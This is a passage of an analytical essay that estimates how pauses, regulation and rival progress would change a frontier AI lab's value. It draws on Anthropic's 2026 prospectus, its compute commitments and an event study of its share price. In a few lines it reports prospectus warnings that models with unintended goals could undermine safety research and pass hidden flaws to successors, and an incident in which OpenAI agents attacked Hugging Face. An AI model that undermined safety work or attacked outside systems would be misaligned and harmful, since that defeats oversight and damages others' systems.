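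But a customer who can leave in a week can return just as quickly when the paused lab releases something better. Suppose a lab would have made $30 billion of profit a year from new models, and loses 40% of that for two years before its customers return. The loss is $24 billion, less than 2% of V. In the worked example, where the same 40% never comes back, the lost business accounts for more than $400 billion. A very high l is therefore plausible only if something keeps customers from returning, such as expensive switching or a rival that keeps pulling further ahead.

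Labs' own statements suggest that l is above zero but don't give its size. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. His stated argument was about safety, since one lab's pause doesn't stop the others, but a large l would give the company a financial reason to reach the same conclusion.

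A slowdown under US law would fall between a lone pause and an industry-wide one, because Chinese labs could carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from published research and from methods that American labs have already proved, so they would have less to learn from if American labs slowed down. The article concludes that limits on American labs' computing power or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the revenue they gave up wouldn't necessarily go to China. With l at 10%, a year-long American pause would reduce the example lab's value by 16%.

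### A small chance of enormous profits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Investors don't have to expect it soon for it to affect a share price. If p is the chance that a lab shares in the profits from AGI, H is what the lab would be worth in today's money if it did, and M is the value of its future models otherwise, then:

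G = p × H + (1 − p) × M

A large enough H makes even a small p valuable. Al Bayan's *تقييم «أنثروبيك» بـ 2 تريليون دولار.. رهان استثماري أم مقامرة مالية؟* gives an extreme scenario in which AI adds $10 trillion to US output by 2030, which it equates to $100 trillion of stock-market value. If one lab captured a tenth of that value, its $10 trillion, discounted for four years at 12%, would be worth $6.2 trillion today. A 5% chance of that outcome adds $309 billion to G, and a 10% chance adds $619 billion, slightly more than half of the G in the worked example. In the 10% case, a permanent cap that ruled out AGI but allowed everything else could remove about half of G without affecting any product now on sale.

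This part of the value is also easily lost. If a news report led investors to lower their estimate of the chance from 10% to 8%, the lab's value would fall by $124 billion, or 8% of V, before any law passed. In a race where the first lab to reach AGI takes most of the profit, a lab that paused alone could lose all of this component but little of the rest.

The published valuations of Anthropic don't explicitly include a $100 trillion scenario. In Khan's optimistic case, the company takes 12% of business spending on software and computing services and is worth $188 a share. In Damodaran's best case, it has $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036 and is worth $4.04 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Anthropic Really Worth?*. Their central estimates, $92 and $77 a share, lie on either side of the $83 that new investors paid. The offer price can therefore be justified without assigning any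 value to such a scenario.

The company's value depends heavily on AI progress. Damodaran's central forecast has revenue approaching $1 trillion by 2036, more than twelve times the October rate, and he expects AI to replace highly paid office workers as well as help them. AI that can replace them may be close to what many people mean by AGI, so the division between p × H and ordinary growth is partly a matter of labels. By Rolfes's calculation in June, even the company's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and today's models are unlikely to bring in that much.

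Companies can also easily claim enormous possible markets. Al Bayan reports that Anthropic estimated its market at $30 trillion, and recalls that the office-rental company WeWork claimed $3 trillion before it declined. A government might also tax or take control of a company that replaced much of the workforce, leaving shareholders with only part of H.

### What different rules do to value

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's revenue was about $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to figures Sacra took from the prospectus. The largest possible fine would therefore have been about $1.06 billion, or 0.07% of the company's value. Other rules could cost hundreds of times as much by reducing what the lab can earn for years.

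| Rule, applied to all labs | What it changes | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of 3% of turnover | cash, once | 0.07% |
| Audits costing $1 billion a year for ever | running costs | 0.6% |
| A 90-day hold on every new release | the date of G | 2% |
| Burdens that cut the profit margin from 32.5% to 27.5% | profits in both S and G | about 15% |
| A permanent cap that removes half of G | the size of G | 40% |

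The reduction in profit margin comes from Damodaran, who expected Anthropic to keep 32.5% of its revenue as operating profit in the long run, then subtracted five percentage points for the cost of regulation. On $1 trillion of revenue, that is $50 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share* reported that he later cut his valuation by about $100 billion for higher computing costs and a greater drag from regulation, but it doesn't separate the two. His figures are judgements and he doesn't tie them to a particular law, but they suggest that many modest burdens could together cost more than a one-year delay for every lab.

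A 90-day hold on releases costs a lab little because the delays don't accumulate. The lab keeps training new models during each hold, so the tenth model reaches customers 90 days late, the same as the first.

Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. This wait can slow each generation, and the delays add up. After five generations, the newest model could be 450 days late, and if all of G were that late, the loss would be 11% of V. The actual loss over those five generations should be lower, because earlier models arrive with shorter delays and researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Anthropic's own 14-day version also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches pointed out that the company decides which work counts as safety work.

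The cost of a testing requirement depends on what happens to a lab that fails. Under Amodei's plan, as summarised in HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk were unacceptable. The tests themselves might cost a few million dollars. But if they brought a 5% chance that the government would stop one lab for a year while its rivals continued, the expected loss in the example would be $28 billion, about 26 times the maximum EU fine.

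### Whether rules protect the leaders

Several critics think that regulation would make the leading labs richer. HotAir, a conservative commentary site, suspects that Amodei's outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic, and repeats a joke that his essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". L'Identità's *La Silicon Valley ha una strana idea delle regole* goes further, describing the call for a slowdown as a way to damage competitors. It suggests that six weeks would be long enough for the technology giants to clear away smaller rivals, but this confuses the proposed slowdown with Anthropic's own six-week delay, which stopped nobody else from working.

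The general argument, that rich labs can afford to comply and small challengers can't, is better than that example. Suppose a rule costs the lab a fraction c of G but removes enough competition to increase its future business by a fraction b. The lab gains if:

(1 − c) × (1 + b) > 1

A 90-day hold on releases reduces G by about 3%, so a lab that gained slightly more than 3% in extra business would come out ahead. To offset burdens that cut profits by 15%, a lab would need about 18% more business. If a cap removed half of G, the lab would have to double its share of the remainder to break even, and a company that already has a large part of the market may be unable to do that.

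The limits Amodei proposes would also bind the leading labs first. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar law would make the leader wait but let a follower use its newest model immediately if a better one already existed elsewhere. A cap on capability would be worse for the leader, which would have to stop at the cap while other labs caught up.

Holding back releases could have the opposite effect. ChinaTalk's article supposes that Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by following American ones. If American labs kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. American labs would sell each model later but have fewer imitators.

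The argument that regulation protects incumbents by keeping out newcomers is therefore plausible for paperwork, testing and release holds, but weak for limits on training or on using AI to build AI. Even the milder rules are risky for incumbents. Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused Amodei of shutting out newcomers, also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because it would control whether anyone could proceed. A regulator with that power could stop Anthropic as easily as it could stop a challenger. Damodaran treats regulation as a net cost to the company.

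### Savings, accidents and fixed bills

A pause postpones most of the spending on training rather than saving it, because the lab still intends to train the model. The investor Gavin Baker said that 75% of Anthropic's spending on computing power goes to training, according to Asianet Newsable. Computing cost the company 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $5.5 billion, so six weeks of training at that rate would cost about $1.9 billion. A pause may also raise S, because Anthropic is short of computing power and can use chips that aren't training a new model to serve paying customers.

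A pause could also pay for itself by preventing an accident. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes listed ways a safety failure can hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. If an accident would halve the example lab's value, a six-week delay that loses no customers breaks even when it lowers the chance of that accident by 2.2 percentage points. A year-long delay for every lab must lower it by 18 points to break even. If a crackdown would permanently remove half of G, the six-week delay must lower the chance of that crackdown by just under 3 points.

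Six weeks of security work might achieve that, but a lab that stops alone can prevent only its own accidents, and governments may punish the whole industry for one company's failure. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's Amodei cited the incident in calling for an industry-wide slowdown, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported. The article suggested that his call might lead the banks running Anthropic's listing to lower their valuation. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had helped lead the company's latest funding round, was unworried and wrote that "the market knows how to price risk". If he was right, the share price already allowed for some chance of an accident, and a pause that reduced that chance could raise the price.

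Fixed bills make delays more expensive. Labs commit to buying computing power years ahead, and suppliers expect payment whether or not the next model is ready. Damodaran treats Anthropic's commitments as nearly $500 billion of debt. If the $1,200 billion of G in the example is what remains after paying $500 billion for computing power, the profits before those payments are worth $1,700 billion. A year's delay for every lab takes 11.3% of that $1,700 billion, while the payments stay the same. The loss therefore rises from 9% of V to 13%, and the loss from a lone pause rises from 37% to 53%.

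Anthropic could avoid some of those payments by leaving its contract with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month, which it can do on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it may struggle to replace the capacity it would lose. Economics Online paraphrases Amodei as saying that a one-year delay in developing powerful AI would bankrupt the company, but it doesn't identify the occasion. Damodaran's figures make immediate bankruptcy unlikely. He expected the listing to lift Anthropic's cash above $200 billion, against about $146 billion of commitments due over the following two years.

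A longer pause would leave a lab less margin against failure. Damodaran gave Anthropic a 10% chance of failure and assumed that failure would destroy half the value of its business, according to Portfolio's *Kiszámolta a világ egyik legismertebb vállalatértékelési szakértője, mennyit érhet az Anthropic* (2026). On those assumptions, a delay that doubled the chance of failure to 20% would reduce the value of the business by about another 5%, on top of the profits the delay postponed or lost.

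## What the labs tell investors about speed, safety and regulation

Outsiders have to guess how much business a lab would lose by falling behind, while its managers can see its sales figures and release plans. Before Anthropic listed, securities law required its managers to tell investors what could go wrong. The prospectus they filed on 26 October 2026 has 335 pages, including 93 of "risk factors", where a company lists whatever might hurt its shareholders.

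It is easy to read too much into risk factors. A shareholder who loses money has a weaker lawsuit if the company warned of the danger, so lawyers include nearly every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. It is also easy to read too much into the length of the risk section. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but that of the quantum-computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400.

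Anthropic was also trying to sell shares, which gave it a reason to play some things down. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought it understated both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A risk factor is therefore good evidence that management recognises a dependency, but the revenue figures and contracts elsewhere in the filing are much more useful for estimating its size.

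### Falling behind rivals

Anthropic warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The company also told them that substantially all of its revenue comes from AI tools, so it has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on if customers leave.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. That share probably overstates the sales Anthropic would lose to a six-month delay, since many customers move to the newest Claude model soon after it appears, partly because it can do the same job for less. Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Without Opus 5.5, most of those customers would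 presumably have kept paying for Opus 5 until a rival offered something clearly better.

The third quarter of 2026 was close to a test of this. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical quality. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% from the previous quarter, down from 145% growth the quarter before. A seasonal dip and a shortage of computing power may explain part of the slowdown. Falling behind seems to have slowed growth too, but the weak period lasted only a few months, and the company kept releasing models throughout.

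### Using AI to build the next AI

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on reaching this stage, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

If management believes that, the share price depends on how quickly the company can use new models to build their successors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used this way would directly delay that work, while an audit requirement would hardly affect it. If the wait applied to every lab, it would still slow the company down, but it wouldn't let a rival finish first.

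Anthropic listed the dangers of the same plan. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with goals its makers didn't intend could undermine that work. CBS News reported a further warning that models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that these flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate".

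David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. That fairly describes the company's two warnings, that it might fail to automate research and that it might fail to do so safely. But a careful lawyer would list both risks, so their inclusion doesn't show which one management fears more.

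### Safety measures, accidents and governments

Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, and could reduce its revenue. This warning is more credible than most because Anthropic gave the example of its recent decision to delay its next training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the company's promises, believes the delay was real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

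Too little safety could also be expensive. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reported that Anthropic has to decide when it has tested a model enough to release it, and that the company admitted its protections might prove inadequate. It could then lose customers and face large claims after an incident. Anthropic also said that a catastrophic accident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders, including staff, would bear the uninsured losses.

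In passages quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a "significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", not only its own, could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic's employees therefore have some financial interest in how careful OpenAI and xAI are. A law that made rivals more careful could protect the value of the employees' shares, even if it also slowed Anthropic.

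Governments can hurt a lab without passing any general law. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks. Light regulation does not protect a lab from either.

### Slowing down alone

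In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a passage in which the company said rivals would also have to stop "in a verifiable manner". The position in the prospectus was much the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but wanted the rest of Amodei's programme for pacing AI development to apply across the industry.

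Tech Trenches called the June promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. The prospectus did leave pacing to the industry, but it also disclosed that the company had delayed on its own for over a month. Management seems willing to lose a few weeks by pausing alone, but not a few quarters. That would make sense if the harm to the company from pausing alone rises steeply once a rival has clearly moved ahead.

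Managers who share Jared Kaplan's safety argument against a company making commitments alone would behave the same way, so readers of the prospectus can't distinguish the two motives. The prospectus is evidence that a long voluntary pause is less likely, because a company secretly planning one would risk lawsuits by telling investors the opposite.

### Adding up the computing bill

Between late October and mid-November 2026, the press variously put Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power at about $450 billion, $475 billion, $800 billion and $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they count different things.

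The lowest figure, from the Wall Street Journal as quoted by thezvi, covers the cloud agreements in a draft of the prospectus. These are contracts to rent computing power in other companies' data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the published prospectus and reached $475 billion for cloud agreements, $25 billion more. About $17 billion of that difference comes from increases in Google's minimum, from $111 billion to $114.5 billion, and Microsoft's, from $31 billion to $44.9 billion.

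Tom's Hardware then added leased chips and planned purchases, which takes the total to about $800 billion.

| Commitment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | $389.9 billion | $389.9 billion |
| Cloud agreements with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller providers | $85.9 billion | $475.8 billion |
| Leases of Google-designed chips from Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $637.0 billion |
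| More Google-designed chips, for delivery in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | $762–787 billion |
| AMD chips | over $20 billion | $782–807 billion |

Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then gave it as $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November. This total covers different commitments from the $800 billion. It omits the last two rows of the table because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explained. The first three rows, with a later increase for Google, come to about $644 billion. If Anthropic's total counts each of them in full, about $250 billion must come from commitments that the October filing didn't itemise.

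Much of that is probably long leases on data centres, since the payments run until 2045. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced one such lease, for twenty years on a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky, to the landlord's accounts. Adding the planned Google and AMD chips to the company's own total would give about $1.05 trillion.

Some of these commitments are easy to get out of. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total at the time, was subject to contractual conditions or rights to cancel. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably make up more than half of that. The proportion was similar in an earlier Reuters count, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. About 80% of at least $518 billion in expected spending over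 a decade was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

### Why fixed payments make slow growth costly

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy at least $265.6 billion of computing power, not counting equipment leases, while its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, by Kahn's figures. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

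Anthropic's compute bills also rise quickly. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). (The total is close to the Wall Street Journal's $450 billion only by coincidence.) After the first year, payments average about $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so current sales couldn't cover those later payments even if Anthropic had no other costs. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

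Suppose that in 2029 a lab expects $240 billion of revenue, $120 billion of computing costs and $60 billion of other costs, which leaves $60 billion of profit. A delayed model then reduces revenue by 20%, to $192 billion. If the lab could cut all its costs by 20% too, profit would fall by 20%, to $48 billion. If it must pay the full $120 billion for computing and can cut only the other costs by 20%, profit falls by 60%, to $24 billion.

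Anthropic's financing adds a smaller penalty. The company may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, or loans that can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reported that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price. Converting all $42 billion at that discount would give Broadcom shares worth $49.4 billion. The extra $7.4 billion would come from the other shareholders, including staff, but it is only about 0.5% of a $1.5 trillion company.

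A short pause would still not endanger Anthropic. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it expected another $84.6 billion from the listing and a private share sale at the middle of its proposed price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If revenue only covered its other costs, that money would pay for the computing until about the end of 2028. Suppliers also bill for much of the capacity only once they deliver it, as Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* about the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use.

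Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it expects to do better nine times out of ten. That leaves room for ordinary bad luck, but he may not have considered a law that stopped new models for a year.

Buying too little computing power also hurts labs. When demand outran supply in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). However, a $2 billion charge for matching charitable gifts accounts for more than the whole loss.

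The commitments make staff wealth depend on revenue growth, which is different from racing. In an industry-wide pause, Anthropic could keep growing for a while by selling its existing models to more businesses, and it could move chips from research to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic paused alone for a long time, customers would have better models to move to, and the company would still have bills to pay.

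### SpaceX and OpenAI

xAI's staff hold SpaceX shares, and SpaceX published a prospectus before its own listing in June. Risk factors took up only 38 of its more than 250 pages. Its contracts show a form of exposure that Anthropic's staff don't have. SpaceX recorded an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, Cape Fear Advisors found. That is $15 billion a year, and later agreements raised the full rate to about $37 billion.

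Income on that scale means SpaceX could earn money from frontier AI even if xAI's own models fell behind. An industry-wide halt to training could threaten that income, because Anthropic would need less computing power and might cancel the deal, unless it could sell the spare capacity to its own customers.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It has filed for a listing confidentially, which US rules allow as long as it makes the filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027 to see how investors receive Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Altman's remark is about timing, so it is little evidence of how far OpenAI's value depends on speed or light regulation. The wait matters to his staff, however, because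 if a slowdown came before the listing, they could still sell their shares only through tender offers.

### The growth that Anthropic's price assumes

At the $83 offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was about 42 times its revenue for the previous twelve months, and its market capitalisation was about 31 times that revenue. The company is growing so fast that the twelve-month total understates its current sales. Using annualised third-quarter revenue, the fully diluted multiple falls to 22.

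By a rough calculation, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 37% a year for five years from the third quarter's pace to justify a valuation of 42 times sales. This assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and will pay eight times revenue in five years, when Anthropic is a more settled business. The company must then be worth $2.64 trillion, which requires about $330 billion of revenue. If revenue grew by 25% a year instead, the same method would value Anthropic today at about $940 billion, which is 37% less than the valuation at 42 times sales. The multiple of eight is a guess, and a buyer who expected a higher one could accept slower growth.

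Analysts disagree about whether such growth is likely. The research firm New Constructs called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". Hindustan Times reported that Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expected Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar was more hopeful. He told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% cut in prices wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current rate.

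Anthropic shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation in mid-August and about $1.5 trillion by late October, a fall of 25%, after quarterly growth dropped from 145% to 45%. Slower growth may not explain the whole fall, because the $2 trillion figure was only talk, and between those dates rivals released new models and Amodei called for a slowdown. When the third-quarter revenue figure came out, thezvi estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by only about 4%, because investors already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

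## How share prices moved on news of slowdowns, rules and rivals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's seventh trading day as a listed company, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for federal limits on AI development and said the company had delayed its next model. The shares closed 15.9% higher, adding about $41 billion to the value of staff options and RSUs. Finance researchers' standard method for testing whether news moved a share price mostly does not support the inference that slowing down caused this gain.

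### The event-study method

An event study compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement that the rest of the market would lead one to expect. The gap is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it tends to follow the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading, typically over several months. Suppose Dana's lab were listed and had an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises 4% on the day the lab announces a pause, the expected rise in its shares is 6%. If they rise only 2%, the abnormal return is minus 4 percentage points, and the pause looks like bad news even though the shares went up.

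The researcher then checks whether the gap is unusual for that share, usually by comparing it with the standard deviation, which measures how widely the share's daily returns scatter. An abnormal return of more than about two standard deviations is unlikely to be chance. That might be a move of 3% for a steady company and 15% for a volatile one.

An abnormal return reflects only what investors didn't already know. If a law would reduce a lab's value by 20% and a speech raises the chance of that law from 10% to 15%, the speech should lower the share price by about 1%. A researcher can't estimate the 20% from that 1% drop without knowing how much the speech changed the law's chances, which is usually unknown.

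### The essay of 30 November

Amodei's second essay set out five principles for federal law. Besides the 60-to-90-day wait, the government testing and the cap on capability, he wanted labs to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. He also wanted independent evaluators to work inside the labs with access like an employee's.

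Amodei also took two positions that were unwelcome to anyone hoping for light rules. In passages thezvi quotes, he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes.

The essay also said that Anthropic, acting on its own, would extend the delay to its next training run if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. The company had transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Many of these staff came from the teams that train and run the models. Smaller research projects continued.

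Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45 that day, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% and the S&P 500 gained 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic had traded for only six sessions before the essay, too few to estimate α or β reliably. The simplest alternative is to set α to zero and β to one, which means subtracting the market's return from Anthropic's. The table also shows other reasonable comparisons.

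| Comparison | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.6% | 15.2 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 14.4 points |
| Nasdaq Composite with a β of 2 | 2.9% | 13.0 points |
| Average of ten chip, storage and optical shares | 6.1% | 9.8 points |

The last row uses the ten hardware companies whose gains EconoTimes listed, from Seagate at 10.6% to AMD at 0.8%. The outlet probably picked several because they had moved a lot, so the row likely overstates how well AI hardware did that day. Still, something besides Anthropic's own news was lifting AI-related shares.

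The gain of 14.4 points, the biggest in Anthropic's short history as a listed company, is a borderline result statistically. The share's closing prices over eight other sessions, from 20 November to 3 December, imply a standard deviation of at least 5.6% a day. The true figure is probably higher, because some of those prices give only the net change over several days and so hide daily swings that cancelled out. With so few days of data, the usual threshold for significance rises to about 2.4 standard deviations. The abnormal return clears it if the daily standard deviation is 5.6%, at 2.6 standard deviations, but not if it is 8%, at 1.8.

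### What else happened that day

MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes on 1 December, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares at the close on 30 November, regardless of the essay. Only 980 million shares, about 7% of the total, had been sold in the offering, so a large compulsory order could move the price considerably.

Nobody has published a firm figure for how much MSCI's change forced funds to buy. JPMorgan estimated that funds would buy about $12.7 billion of shares for a similar event, Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). That would be 119 million shares at the closing price on 30 November. MarketBeat counted about 376 million shares traded on 30 November, 27% above the average session. If the MSCI purchases were of similar size, they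 made up nearly a third of that day's trading.

The timing of the rise also suggests that the index addition drove it. The shares were already more than 3% higher before the market opened, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Tech Trenches noted that they were up about 7% on the morning that the delay made headlines, and they rose about another 8% by the close. Investors can read a 4,000-word essay in half an hour, and they usually trade on important news within minutes. A rise that builds through the afternoon, towards the time when index funds must buy, looks more like those funds buying than investors reacting to the essay.

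Price rises caused by compulsory buying often fade once the buying stops, but the shares gained about another 5% over the next two sessions. That is some evidence that investors had changed their view of the company, though traders may also have been buying ahead of the Nasdaq 100 decision. Index membership doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX's shares, for example, fell nearly 7% when they joined the same index in July.

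Anthropic had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, Friday 27 November, with no essay to explain it. If the same forces were equally strong on Monday, they would account for all but about 4% of that day's rise. This subtraction is crude, but it shows how easily momentum from a rebound could be mistaken for a reaction to policy.

MarketBeat's automated note was one of the few to label the day's news as good or bad for the shares. It counted an analyst's revenue estimate as good and the training delay as bad. The analyst, Jeff Pu of GF Securities, thought Anthropic's run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat gives no earlier forecast from Pu, so it is unclear whether he had raised his estimate. Investors could have found the forecast either reassuring or disappointing. It implies growth of 10% in two months, or about 77% a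 year, which is well above the 37% a year that would justify a valuation of 42 times past sales but much slower than Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter alone.

The essay also contained commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the session, and Mynavi News attributed the falls to that passage. If Claude can replace business software, investors had a reason to buy Anthropic as well as to sell Salesforce. An event study that labels the whole essay "slowdown" would wrongly attribute any resulting rise in Anthropic's price to the slowdown.

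UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that a few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Their statement could have raised or lowered Anthropic's share price. Limits on every lab would restrict Anthropic's future products, but a rival that also slowed down would be less likely to take its customers. In the worked example of a $1,500 billion lab, a year's delay costs 37% of the lab's value if it stops alone and 9% if every lab stops. For shareholders who already expected Anthropic to slow down, any sign that the other labs had become more likely to join it than to let it stop alone would be good news.

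### Why the delay could hardly have moved the price

On 26 October, the prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month. Everyone who paid $83 a share in November could have known about it, so the price should already have reflected most of its cost. The second essay added the new start date, the possibility of a further extension and the 14-day wait, which Anthropic presented as an experiment.

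Even if the whole delay was news to investors, six weeks with no business lost to rivals would cost the lab about 1% of its value, according to the worked example. Daily returns scatter by at least 5.6%, so a researcher would need about 125 similar announcements to detect an effect of that size reliably, and there has been only one.

The legislative proposals were newer, but investors had to weigh them by the chance that Congress would adopt them. In the example, a mandatory wait that delayed all of a lab's future profits by 450 days would reduce the lab's value by 11%. If the essay raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points, it should have lowered the share price by about half a percent.

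That chance may already have changed before the essay appeared. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. Their leaders had joined calls for AI legislation, but President Trump had dismissed such calls and could veto a bill. Investors who follow politics would have updated their estimates after the elections, several weeks before Amodei's essay.

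The essay might even have reassured investors who feared stricter limits. Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported complaints that he had asked for too little in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). One came from Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent cap that removes half of the example lab's future profits would reduce its value by 40%. An investor who thought Amodei's milder plan made Casar's bill one percentage point less likely could therefore value the shares 0.4% higher, which nearly cancels the expected cost of the waiting period.

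The day's trading rules out a 20% fall caused by the essay. If its new information had lowered the share price that much, everything else that happened would have had to raise the price by 43% to produce the observed abnormal return. Index buying and optimism among AI investors can't plausibly do that in one session. If the essay had lowered the price by 5%, the other influences would have had to add about 20%, which is unlikely but possible for a share this volatile. Effects of 1% or 2% in either direction fit the evidence equally well.

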